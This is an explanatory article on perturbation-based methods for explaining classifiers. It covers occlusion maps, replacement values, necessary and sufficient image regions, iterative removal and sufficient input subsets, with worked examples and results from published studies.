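# Perturbation-based explanation of classifiers: occlusion, iterative removal, noise injection and neuron ablation

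## What it means for a classifier to rely on part of its input

Perturbation-based explanation shows which parts of an input a machine-learning classifier depends on. An investigator changes something in the input, for instance by covering a piece of a photograph, then runs the classifier again and compares the new output with the old one. The investigator can also disable individual neurons inside a neural network and make the same comparison. Researchers have perturbed text, video and software code, but images are by far the most common case, according to the survey *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021).

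A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph represented as a grid of pixel values, and returns one number per class. This number, the *class score*, is either a raw value (a logit) or the probability computed from it. The class with the highest score is the classifier's decision. A score can change without changing the decision, for example by falling from 0.9 to 0.6 while remaining the highest.

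Most image classification uses convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights across the image and records how strongly each grid matches at each position. Later layers do the same to the resulting maps, so their values depend on larger and larger areas of the image. A final layer turns the last maps into class scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others, and the network computes the class scores from the last layer's output.

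### Why the weights are not an explanation

Experiments are needed even though every weight in such a network can be inspected. A linear classifier, the simplest case, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that its weights are the same for every image, so they cannot show what mattered in one particular image. For a linear classifier, multiplying each weight by its pixel does help, because the score is the sum of those products.

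This approach does not work for deep networks. Non-linear steps between the layers, such as setting every negative value to zero, determine whether a given weight affects the output for a given image. A weight's effect therefore depends on many other weights and pixels. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) observes that how a network with millions of parameters reaches a prediction is unclear even to its developers.

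One could instead measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, computed that derivative for a small convolutional network and ten images of the handwritten digit 0. On the images that the network classified correctly with the highest probabilities, the derivatives were close to zero almost everywhere, because the score was already so near its maximum that a tiny change to a pixel could barely change it. These derivatives don't show that the ink was unimportant, since removing it altogether is a much larger change.

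High accuracy doesn't show which part of the input a classifier relies on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in the picture. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Ivanovs and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a classifier found horses in a standard image collection with unusually high precision because some of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. It missed the horse when the tag was removed, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when the tag was pasted onto it.

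### Masks and replacement values

To remove part of an image in a controlled way, one needs a *mask*, a map of values from 0 to 1 that marks what to keep (1) and what to remove (0). One also needs a *replacement value*, which is whatever goes into the hole. If x is the original input, m the mask and r the replacement, the perturbed input is

x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × r

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 and the replacement is a grey of 128. A mask value of 1 leaves the pixel at 200, a value of 0 turns it to 128, and a value of 0.5 gives 164. The investigator then compares the class score for x′ with the class score for x.

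Most models need a value for every part of their input, so removing a part means choosing what to replace it with (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). Their paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, shows that 26 explanation methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a part, which output to record, and how to combine the results of many removals into one answer.

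Common fillings for images are a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the original, and each can affect the score in its own way. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green filling may count as evidence of grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Blurring can leave some of the original evidence in place, since a blurred seashore still looks much like a seashore. A change in score therefore always reflects both the loss of the original content and the effect of the filling, and it is harder to interpret when x′ is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

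### Observing and intervening

A classifier *causally relies* on part of its input if changing that part, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. Snow may appear in every training photograph labelled "polar bear" even if the classifier ignores snow completely. Testing whether it relies on snow requires an *intervention*, which means replacing the snowy pixels, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and running the classifier again. Any change in the score must then be due to the edit. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

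*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which observed data make an input with no effect seem relevant. A function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose that in the data the two inputs are always equal, and that 0 and 1 are equally common. The average output is 0.5 overall but 1 among the cases where x₂ is 1, so x₂ appears to matter. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ from its usual distribution, regardless of x₂, the average output is 0.5 and the apparent influence disappears.

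Researchers disagree about whether intervening is the right way to drop a feature. Covert and colleagues argue that the removed part should take values that are likely given the part that remains, because only this choice agrees with the standard axioms of probability. Janzing and colleagues hold the opposite view, and they are right when the question is what a classifier uses. In the polar bear example, if the filling must be whatever usually surrounds a polar bear, "removing" the snow puts snow back, and the score will barely change however heavily the classifier depends on snow. Filling by likelihood measures what information a region carries about the answer, which is reasonable to want to know but depends on the data as much as on the function.

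Some practical evidence also supports the interventional approach. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares it with the observational approach on a model that predicts loan default. Changing the features that the interventional scores ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk far more than changing those that the observational scores ranked highest.

Intervening, however, can require giving a function inputs that it would never receive in ordinary use. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which two inputs are always equal in the data and the function returns their average. Either input alone predicts the output perfectly, so each is dispensable, judging by the data. Yet the function uses both, returning 0 for the pair (0, 0) and 1 for the pair (2, 0). Demonstrating this dependence requires a pair with unequal values, such as (2, 0), which never occurs in the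 data.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Which part of the image matters?" can mean at least three things.

Asking what a classifier relies on can mean asking what it uses on one particular input. This is the *local* question, and an intervention on a single photograph addresses it directly. The answer applies only to that photograph, since a classifier may depend on snow in one picture and on a bear's outline in the next.

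Reliance can also refer to what the classifier uses in general. By the strict definition in Raskutti and colleagues, a feature is irrelevant to a function if the same output could be computed from the other features alone, for every possible input. If changing the snow in one photograph changes the score, then snow is relevant for at least some inputs, but finding no change in a thousand photographs doesn't prove that it's irrelevant for all of them. Averaging over many inputs can also hide a dependence. Their example is a function that multiplies two independent inputs, the second of which averages zero. Raising the first input increases the output in some cases and decreases it in others, so the average effect is zero. A general answer therefore requires looking at the spread of the local results as well as their mean.

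The question can also be what causes the label in the world, which perturbing an image cannot show. Janzing and colleagues stress that the inputs cause the output only within the technical system, whatever the causal order outside the computer. In a medical scan, the tumour produces the bright pixels, so painting over them may change the classifier's diagnosis but does not affect the tumour. Finding causes in the world requires interventions in the world, such as randomised trials. The questions have different answers for the horse photographs, because the copyright tag determined the classifier's decision but had no part in making the animal a horse.

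### Necessary and sufficient regions

Even for one classifier and one photograph, "relying on" a region can mean that the region is *necessary* or that it is *sufficient*. A region is necessary if removing it while keeping the rest of the input changes the decision, and sufficient if it preserves the decision on its own. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. Either property can hold without the other, since people need more than air to live and fish also have spines.

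Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, test whether an image region is necessary by masking it and keeping the rest, and whether it is sufficient by keeping it and masking the rest. The whole image is always sufficient, so the region of interest is a minimal sufficient one, which would stop being sufficient if any more of it were masked. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same notion to medical images.

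Sufficient regions can be surprisingly small. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which one animal, with parts of its face and whiskers, was enough for over 90% confidence in "seal", though a much larger region had to be removed to destroy that confidence. Kelly and Chockler report an image of a washbasin that ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, classified correctly with a score of 0.6. A tiny region of the image scored only 0.04 for "washbasin". That region counts as sufficient because "washbasin" still scored higher than every other class, but few people would call it the evidence behind the original 0.6.

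A sufficient region may not stay sufficient when more of the original photograph is restored. In another of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", and the full photograph was also classified as "ladybug", but restoring a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changed the decision to "eft", a young newt. Such cases undermine a useful rule, that every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. The rule would hold if adding pixels to a sufficient region never changed the decision, because a sufficient region wholly outside a necessary one would then preserve the decision when the necessary one was removed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves a version of the rule for scores, but has to assume this kind of stability.

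That paper also defines necessity more strictly. A change of decision isn't enough, because removing the region must bring the score close to what the classifier gives when it has no information about the input. Other papers treat both properties as matters of degree. For example, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) holds one feature fixed, lets all the others vary, and estimates sufficiency from how rarely the output can still be changed.

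### Two regions, two classifiers

The difference is easy to calculate in a toy case where an image has two regions, A (the bear) and B (the snow). A classifier gives the class "polar bear" a score of either 0.9 or 0.1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a yes. We assume that the replacement value adds no evidence of its own. In the OR version, the classifier gives 0.9 if either region is present, while in the AND version it needs both.

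| What remains of the image | Score, OR version | Score, AND version |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B only (A removed) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A only (B removed) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the OR version, removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 0.8, so each region is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing one region at a time would give the same two zeros for a classifier that ignored both bear and snow. In the AND version, removing either region or both lowers the output by 0.8, because both regions are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. The separate losses add up to 0 in the OR version and 1.6 in the AND version, although the joint loss is 0.8 in both.

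These difficulties appear in simulations by Raskutti and colleagues. In one, six relevant features formed three pairs of near-duplicates. A method that refits the model without one feature at a time and records the loss in accuracy gave little importance to any of the six, and their scores could not be distinguished from the random errors in the scores of twelve irrelevant features. This is the OR case, except that the model is refitted rather than fixed. Starting from nothing and adding features has the opposite problem, because under AND the first region added changes nothing. In another simulation, the response depended on products of paired features, and a score based on each feature's smallest contribution to any combination was zero for all of them.

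Each method in the sections that follow will be put to both versions, beginning with the simplest, which covers one region at a time.

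## Sliding a patch across the image, 2013 to 2014

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or just uses the surroundings. They covered one small part of the photograph at a time and observed the output, a procedure now known as *occlusion*. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) trace the idea to a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which compares a classifier's prediction with the prediction it would make if one input feature were unknown.

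Zeiler and Fergus used an eight-layer convolutional network that closely followed AlexNet, which had set a record in the 2012 ImageNet competition. They trained their network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The grey square

The procedure needs only the ability to run the classifier:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched photograph and note the class score.
2. Put a grey square over the top left corner and run the classifier again.
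3. Note the new class score, and which class now has the highest one.
4. Move the square a fixed distance to the right and repeat. At the end of the row, move it down by the same distance and start again from the left.
5. Arrange the results in a grid according to where the square was.

Each run uses a mask that is 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, with grey as the replacement value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the importance of a patch p as f(x) − f(x without p), where f is the class score. The resulting grid is an *attribution map*, which gives each region a number for its importance to the class score. Zeiler and Fergus instead plotted the probability of the correct class, so low values marked the important places. They also plotted a second map with the most probable label at each position of the square.

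The first of three photographs showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The network still classified the image as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it switched to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the *unit* in the network's fifth layer that responded most strongly to the untouched image. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, one channel of a layer, which holds all the values that one learned filter produces across the image. In the second photograph, of a car, this unit responded to text on the car, yet the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. In the third, which showed a dog among people, the unit responded to human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many units at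 once. Covering parts of the image thus revealed that the strongest activity in a layer is a poor guide to what the decision depends on.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the examples "clearly show" the network localising the object. This seems right for the dog's face in the first photograph, but a sliding square is much better at detecting reliance on a compact object than on a background. Suppose a classifier recognises polar bears by snow, and snow fills half the picture. A small square covers only a fraction of the snow at a time, so the score may hardly change wherever it is placed on the snow. The same square can cover the whole bear, which could lower the score if the bear contributes at all. Sharp drops over the object in three photographs therefore show that the object mattered in those photographs, but not that the surroundings were irrelevant.

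Zintgraf and colleagues later found a case where the surroundings did seem to matter. They used a refined version of occlusion on a photograph of a balloon, and the map for AlexNet put more weight on the sky than the maps for two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG. VGG's map highlighted the balloon's basket. This evidence also comes from a single photograph, but AlexNet is very similar to the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied.

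### Covering the same part of five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images to test whether a convolutional network learns that the left eye of one dog corresponds to the left eye of another. Nothing in the network's design specifies this correspondence.

They picked five photographs of dogs facing the camera at random and hid the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For each photograph, they recorded all the values in a layer before and after hiding that part, and kept only the direction in which each value changed. They then measured how often these directions differed between each pair of photographs. If hiding the left eye always raises and lowers the same values, the directions will rarely differ.

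| Part hidden | Disagreement, layer 5 | Disagreement, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, hiding an eye had a more consistent effect than hiding a random part of the dog. By layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared, which Zeiler and Fergus suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. They claim only "some degree of correspondence", based on ten pairs of photographs, and the ranges for the nose and for random parts overlap. Position may also explain some of the effect, because layer 5 still encodes where things are in the image, and the eyes of dogs photographed from the front tend to be in similar places.

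### Measuring what one unit responds to

A year later, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion to study single units instead of the class score. Each unit's value in a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the image, its *receptive field*. The network's design fixes the maximum size of this area, but pixels near its edge may have almost no influence. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how large the area is in practice.

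"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" (2014) studied two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet objects and the other, Places-CNN, on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, the study selected the images that activated it most strongly from a pool of 200,000. It then moved an 11-pixel square across each image in steps of 3 pixels, which gave about 5,000 covered copies per original, and mapped how much the unit's value changed at each position. It centred each map on the place where the unit had responded most, then averaged the unit's maps.

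Their squares contained random pixel values. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges and that a plain grey square may add features of its own.

The measured receptive fields in the first pooling layer of Places-CNN averaged 17.8 pixels wide, close to the theoretical 19. The gap grew with depth. In the last pooling layer, pool5, the measured width was 72 pixels and the theoretical width was 195, so the measured field covered about 14% of the theoretical area. The measured width in the same layer of the ImageNet network was 70.3 pixels.

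A deep unit can therefore respond to something fairly local, such as a lamp, even though most of the image could in principle affect it. The 72 pixels mark the region where a small local change clearly affects the unit's response to images that already excite it. Pixels farther out may still have a weak effect, or an effect when changed together.

### Patch size, stride and cost

The *stride* is the distance between neighbouring patch positions. For an image N pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and a stride of s, the number of positions along one side is (N − p)/s + 1, rounded down. For a 35-pixel patch moving in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image, this is (224 − 35)/8 + 1 ≈ 24.6, which gives 24 positions per side and 24 × 24 = 576 runs of the classifier. Without padding, the patch never reaches the last 5 pixels on the right and at the bottom. A stride of 4 takes 2,304 runs, and a stride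 of 1 takes 36,100.

These numbers are for one image and one filling. Zintgraf and colleagues moved a 10-pixel window one pixel at a time and tried ten different fillings at each position, which required more than 460,000 runs for a 224-pixel image. With the graphics processors of the time, one image took 20 minutes on AlexNet and 70 minutes on VGG.

Medical scans are often three-dimensional, which increases the number of runs needed. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* describes moving a mask of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) through brain scans without overlap. A volume 150 voxels wide in each direction would require 125,000 runs per patient. Pathologists' images of tissue samples are also very large, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes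 occlusion as feasible only on selected tiles.

There is a shortcut. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel once, and then estimates the score of each covered image as

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + the sum over all pixels of (derivative × change in the pixel)

After that, each position needs only a simple sum instead of another run of the classifier. The estimate assumes that covering a patch is a small change, which is doubtful where it matters most. When a confident classifier's derivatives are close to zero, as they were for the handwritten digits, the formula predicts that hiding the digit has almost no effect.

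Patch size affects how the map looks as well as how much computation it takes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a faster attribution method based on derivatives in the last convolutional layer. They also made occlusion maps of one photograph for the class "tiger cat" with patches 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel image, the smallest patch covers 0.2% of the area and the largest 16%. They preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Zintgraf and colleagues, who filled the patch differently, chose 10 pixels for much the same reason. Both choices concern the map's appearance, not whether it describes the network correctly.

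No patch size is simply correct. A small patch over a cat's ear leaves most of the ear visible, which may be enough for the classifier. A large patch hides the ear, the eye and some of the sofa behind them, and the method attributes the resulting loss to all three. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised to find that replacing even one pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet, though it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. They also report that the maps for larger windows were not simple averages of those for smaller ones, which is to be expected if losses aren't additive, as in the two-region example.

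Occlusion maps soon became a standard for judging other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that a faithful explanation should agree with the effect of masking patches, and compared several attribution methods with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation (1 for an identical ordering of regions, 0 for no relation) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older derivative-based method. Grad-CAM agreed better, but its correlation was still low, and a different patch size would have produced different occlusion maps to compare against.

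### Which score to record

The map also depends on whether one records the logit or the probability. A logit scores one class alone, but probabilities must add up to 1, so a class's probability can fall either because evidence for it was removed or because another class's logit rose.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, African and Indian elephant, with logits of 6 and 5 for a photograph. The probability of "African elephant" is then 0.73. Hiding the trunk lowers both logits by 3, but the probability stays at 0.73 because it depends only on their difference. Hiding the ears lowers only the African logit, by 2, and the probability drops to 0.27. A map of the African logit would therefore rank the trunk above the ears, even though hiding the trunk has no effect on the probability.

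Zintgraf and colleagues saw this pattern in AlexNet. For one photograph, the network's three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The three maps based on logits looked alike, but the maps based on probabilities differed, with the ears as the crucial region. Logits help explain why the image was classified as an elephant, and probabilities help explain why it was classified as one kind rather than another, so a published map is hard to interpret without knowing which it uses.

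Another drawback of probabilities is that they barely change near 0 and 1. For the output layer, Zintgraf and colleagues therefore measured the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). On that scale, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is 3.3 and a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is 0.6, although the second is eleven times larger as a difference in probability.

### Leaving out one word

In text, the natural equivalent of an image patch is a word. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment label. For each word, they averaged this change over all test examples containing it.

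The most accurate of their three networks was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions. Its most important word was "masterpiece", with a score of 104, followed by "sweetest" at 47 and "dreadful" at 44. In a simpler recurrent network, "masterpiece" scored only 3.3. The formula may explain part of this gap, because dividing by the original log-probability inflates the score when the classifier was nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 gives a relative change of 68, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives 1.4.

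Some words had negative importance: the network did better without them. In a favourable review containing the phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", erasing "bonehead" improved the network's prediction. Li and colleagues used such cases to find sources of error, such as a negative word that the context turns into praise. Image maps also have negative regions, where covering part of the image raises the score, often because that part belonged to a competing class.

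### Occlusion in recent medical and scientific work

Occlusion is still in regular use, particularly in medicine. *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025) applied it to an Inception convolutional network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from scans of sugar uptake in the brain. The researchers masked patches of scans from the North American ADNI collection and from FLENI, a neurological institute in Argentina, and compared the resulting maps. The important regions were strong and concentrated in ADNI, but more diffuse and in different places in FLENI, where the network was also less accurate. The researchers suspect this is due to differences in structure or brightness between the two sets of scans. They compared representative examples by eye, but the maps still gave them a reason to distrust the network on the new population that accuracy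 alone would not have given.

A comparison like this needs the size of the drops as well as their location. Jovovic, Popovic and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise people with colorectal cancer from retinal photographs in *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs*. They made occlusion maps to see which parts of the retina the network used, and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging over patients. This makes the maps comparable in shape, but a map whose largest drop was 0.01 then looks as vivid as one whose largest drop was 0.6.

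One useful control is to cover random regions of the same size. *Label-free ultraviolet photoacoustic microscopy for multiscale structural phenotyping of epithelial morphogenesis* reports this control for a classifier of lab-grown intestinal tissue. Covering the highest-ranked regions lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.0273 on average, compared with 0.0063 for random regions, so the map ranked regions better than chance. But the effects were small and varied a lot between images, with a spread of 0.0289 around the 0.0273 average.

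An investigator who already knows where the object is doesn't need to slide a patch across the image. Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, studied networks that search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant source. They set the pixels in chosen regions to zero and found that the networks were highly sensitive to losing the distant source's light, which is the evidence an astronomer would want them to use.

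*Artifact-Controlled Multi-Vertebral Transfer Learning Ensemble for Patient-Level Three-Class Osteoporosis Screening* covered the marked region of interest in CT images of the lower spine from 190 patients. Accuracy fell from 74.7% to 67.4%, a statistically significant drop, and the diagnosis changed for 25 patients. Covering one region cannot show whether the classifier made little use of that region in the other 165 patients, or used it but had enough evidence elsewhere to reach the same diagnosis.

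### One patch and two regions

In the two-region example, a patch just large enough to hide the bear (A) or the snow (B) gives a map that correctly marks both regions in the AND version. In the OR version the map is blank, even though the classifier's output of 0.9 depends entirely on A and B. This happens because occlusion finds only necessary regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the more general point that occlusion measures what a patch adds to the otherwise complete input and ignores every other combination. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* raises a related objection for brain scans, that occlusion tests only local neighbourhoods while distant regions work together.

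Chest X-rays suggest that redundancy of this kind is common in practice. *Mask of Truth* took networks trained on whole X-rays and tested them on images showing only the lungs and images showing everything except the lungs. For every condition tested, the networks did better on the images without lungs. A small patch moving over a lung could produce a faint map for such a network, and a reader might conclude that the network uses nothing in particular. The diffuse maps from FLENI are ambiguous in the same way.

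A larger patch helps only if A and B are side by side. It can then hide both at once, and the score drops by 0.8 under both OR and AND, but the map no longer shows whether both regions were necessary or either one was enough. If the regions are far apart, the investigator has to cover two places at the same time. With 576 positions, there are 165,600 pairs to test, and evidence that occurs in three places would require testing triples.

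## Removing segments until the decision changes, 2014 to 2021

*Iterative removal* takes less computation than testing every pair or triple of patches. The investigator covers parts one after another, least important first, and leaves each one covered until the classifier changes its decision. The parts still uncovered just before the change form a small region that is sufficient for the original decision, which occlusion does not search for.

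The idea comes from neuroscience. In the early 1990s, Tanaka studied neurons in a part of the monkey's visual cortex that responds to objects. He started with an object that strongly excited a neuron, then simplified a picture of it step by step. *Exploration of complex visual feature spaces for object perception* (Leeds, Pyles and Tarr, 2014) describes his aim as finding the minimal stimulus that drives a neuron as strongly as the complete object. The neurons responded to fairly simple patterns that resembled features of the original objects. In experiments of this kind, the response often grew as the picture became simpler, perhaps because the removed parts had been suppressing it. Artificial networks behave similarly, which makes the results below harder to interpret.

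### Minimal images of scenes

Zhou and colleagues, who cite Tanaka as a precedent, used iterative removal in 2014 to find out what Places-CNN needs in order to recognise a scene. Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without looking further ahead:

1. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and cut it into segments along its edges.
2. Remove each segment on its own, note the score for the correct class, and put the segment back.
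3. Permanently remove the segment whose absence lowered the score least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies the image.

A photograph with 20 segments takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs of the classifier. Zhou and colleagues removed segments by editing the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixels, a computer graphics technique that tends to avoid hard edges around the removed areas. The resulting "minimal image representations" of bedrooms usually contained the bed, and those of art galleries contained the paintings.

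They then repeated the experiment on photographs in which people had outlined and named every object, removing whole objects instead of automatically drawn segments. The minimal images of bedrooms kept the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Those of bookstores kept the bookcase in 96% of cases, books in 68% and shelves in 67%. For amusement parks, the carousel was the object kept most often, in 75% of cases.

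Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network recognises scenes largely by detecting objects. The second experiment can't show that by itself, because it could only keep or remove whole labelled objects, so anything that remained had to be an object. The difference between beds and walls is more informative, because nearly every bedroom has walls and they usually fill much of the picture, yet the network could generally recognise the bedroom without them if the bed remained.

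### Sufficient input subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defined precisely what iterative removal should find. Let f(x) be the class score for an input x, and let τ be a threshold the score has to reach, such as 0.7. For a set S of features (pixels or words), let x_S be the input with every feature outside S masked. A *sufficient input subset* is a set S that satisfies f(x_S) ≥ τ and has no proper subset that also satisfies it.

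One input may contain several such subsets, so Carter and colleagues look for a collection of non-overlapping ones. The collection is complete when masking all of its subsets brings the score below τ.

The search first removes features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the highest score. It continues until nothing is left and records the order. It then restores features in reverse order and stops as soon as the score reaches τ. The restored features form the first subset. The search masks them and starts again on the rest of the input.

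Removing every feature before adding any back is useful because the score can fall below the threshold and then recover as more features are removed. In that case, a search that stops at the first dip, as Zhou and colleagues' algorithm does, ends with a larger subset than it needs.

Carter and colleagues replaced each removed feature with its average over the data. Random values drawn from the data had about the same effect, while zeros changed the predictions more.

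The number of classifier evaluations grows with the square of the number of features. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 features, so finding one subset takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 evaluations.

The most convincing results came from biology. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets to examine convolutional networks that predict whether a given protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know many of the short DNA patterns that these proteins bind to. The sufficient subsets matched those patterns better than the other attribution methods' selections did, which independently confirms that the subsets contain real evidence.

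They also compared two networks of similar accuracy on handwritten digits. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly short connected strokes, while those of a simpler fully connected network were scattered over the whole digit. A subset from one network was usually insufficient for the other. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applied the same definition to models that process program code.

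### OR, AND and the order of removal

The procedure can distinguish the two versions of the two-region example. With a threshold of 0.5, removing either the bear or the snow from the OR version leaves the score at 0.9, so the search has to break a tie. If it removes the bear, the snow alone still gives 0.9 and becomes the first subset. The search then masks the snow and starts again on the rest of the image, where the bear alone also gives 0.9. It ends with two subsets of one region each.

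In the AND version, neither region reaches 0.5 alone, so the search returns a single subset containing both. Carter and colleagues show that this also holds for classifiers that take the maximum (OR) or minimum (AND) of several scores computed from separate groups of features. If the classifier ignored both regions, neither would appear in any subset, so the procedure also distinguishes that case from OR, which an occlusion map does not.

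This advantage depends on repeating the search. After one round, the OR version yields only the snow, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier ignores bears. Only the program's tie-breaking determines whether the snow or the bear comes up first.

A greedy search can also miss the smallest subset. Suppose an image with regions P, Q and R scores 0.95. P alone scores 0.9, while Q and R score 0.94 together but only 0.2 each. Removing either Q or R from the whole image lowers the score to 0.90, but removing P lowers it only to 0.94, so the search removes P first and ends up with the subset of Q and R. The second round finds P in this case, but the search will never find a smallest subset that shares a region with one it has already found and masked. Carter and colleagues guarantee only that no single feature can be dropped from a subset, and that the search did not come across a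 smaller sufficient subset.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) addresses this with beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step and can return several minimal sufficient sets for one image. To limit computation, it divides the image into a coarse grid and searches only the patches that an attribution map ranks highest.

### Reducing a question to one word

Sufficient subsets can be strange, which is easier to see in text. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced *input reduction*, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a sentence as long as the model keeps its prediction. To make the result as short as possible, Feng and colleagues added a beam search that could remove any of the five least important words.

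Feng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a phrase in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open a second one. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still gave the right answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words remained in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA.

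Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the models had classified correctly. They showed the originals to one group of people and the reduced versions to another.

| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, implied | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, left open | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradicted | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

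The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers. People did much worse in most cases, but hardly any worse where the second sentence was left open. When asked to choose between a reduced sentence and one of the same length with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph named the practice grounds of both teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". After that, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's answer and confidence stayed the same. Feng and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence, since nothing in training had taught the model to be unsure about a question that makes no sense.

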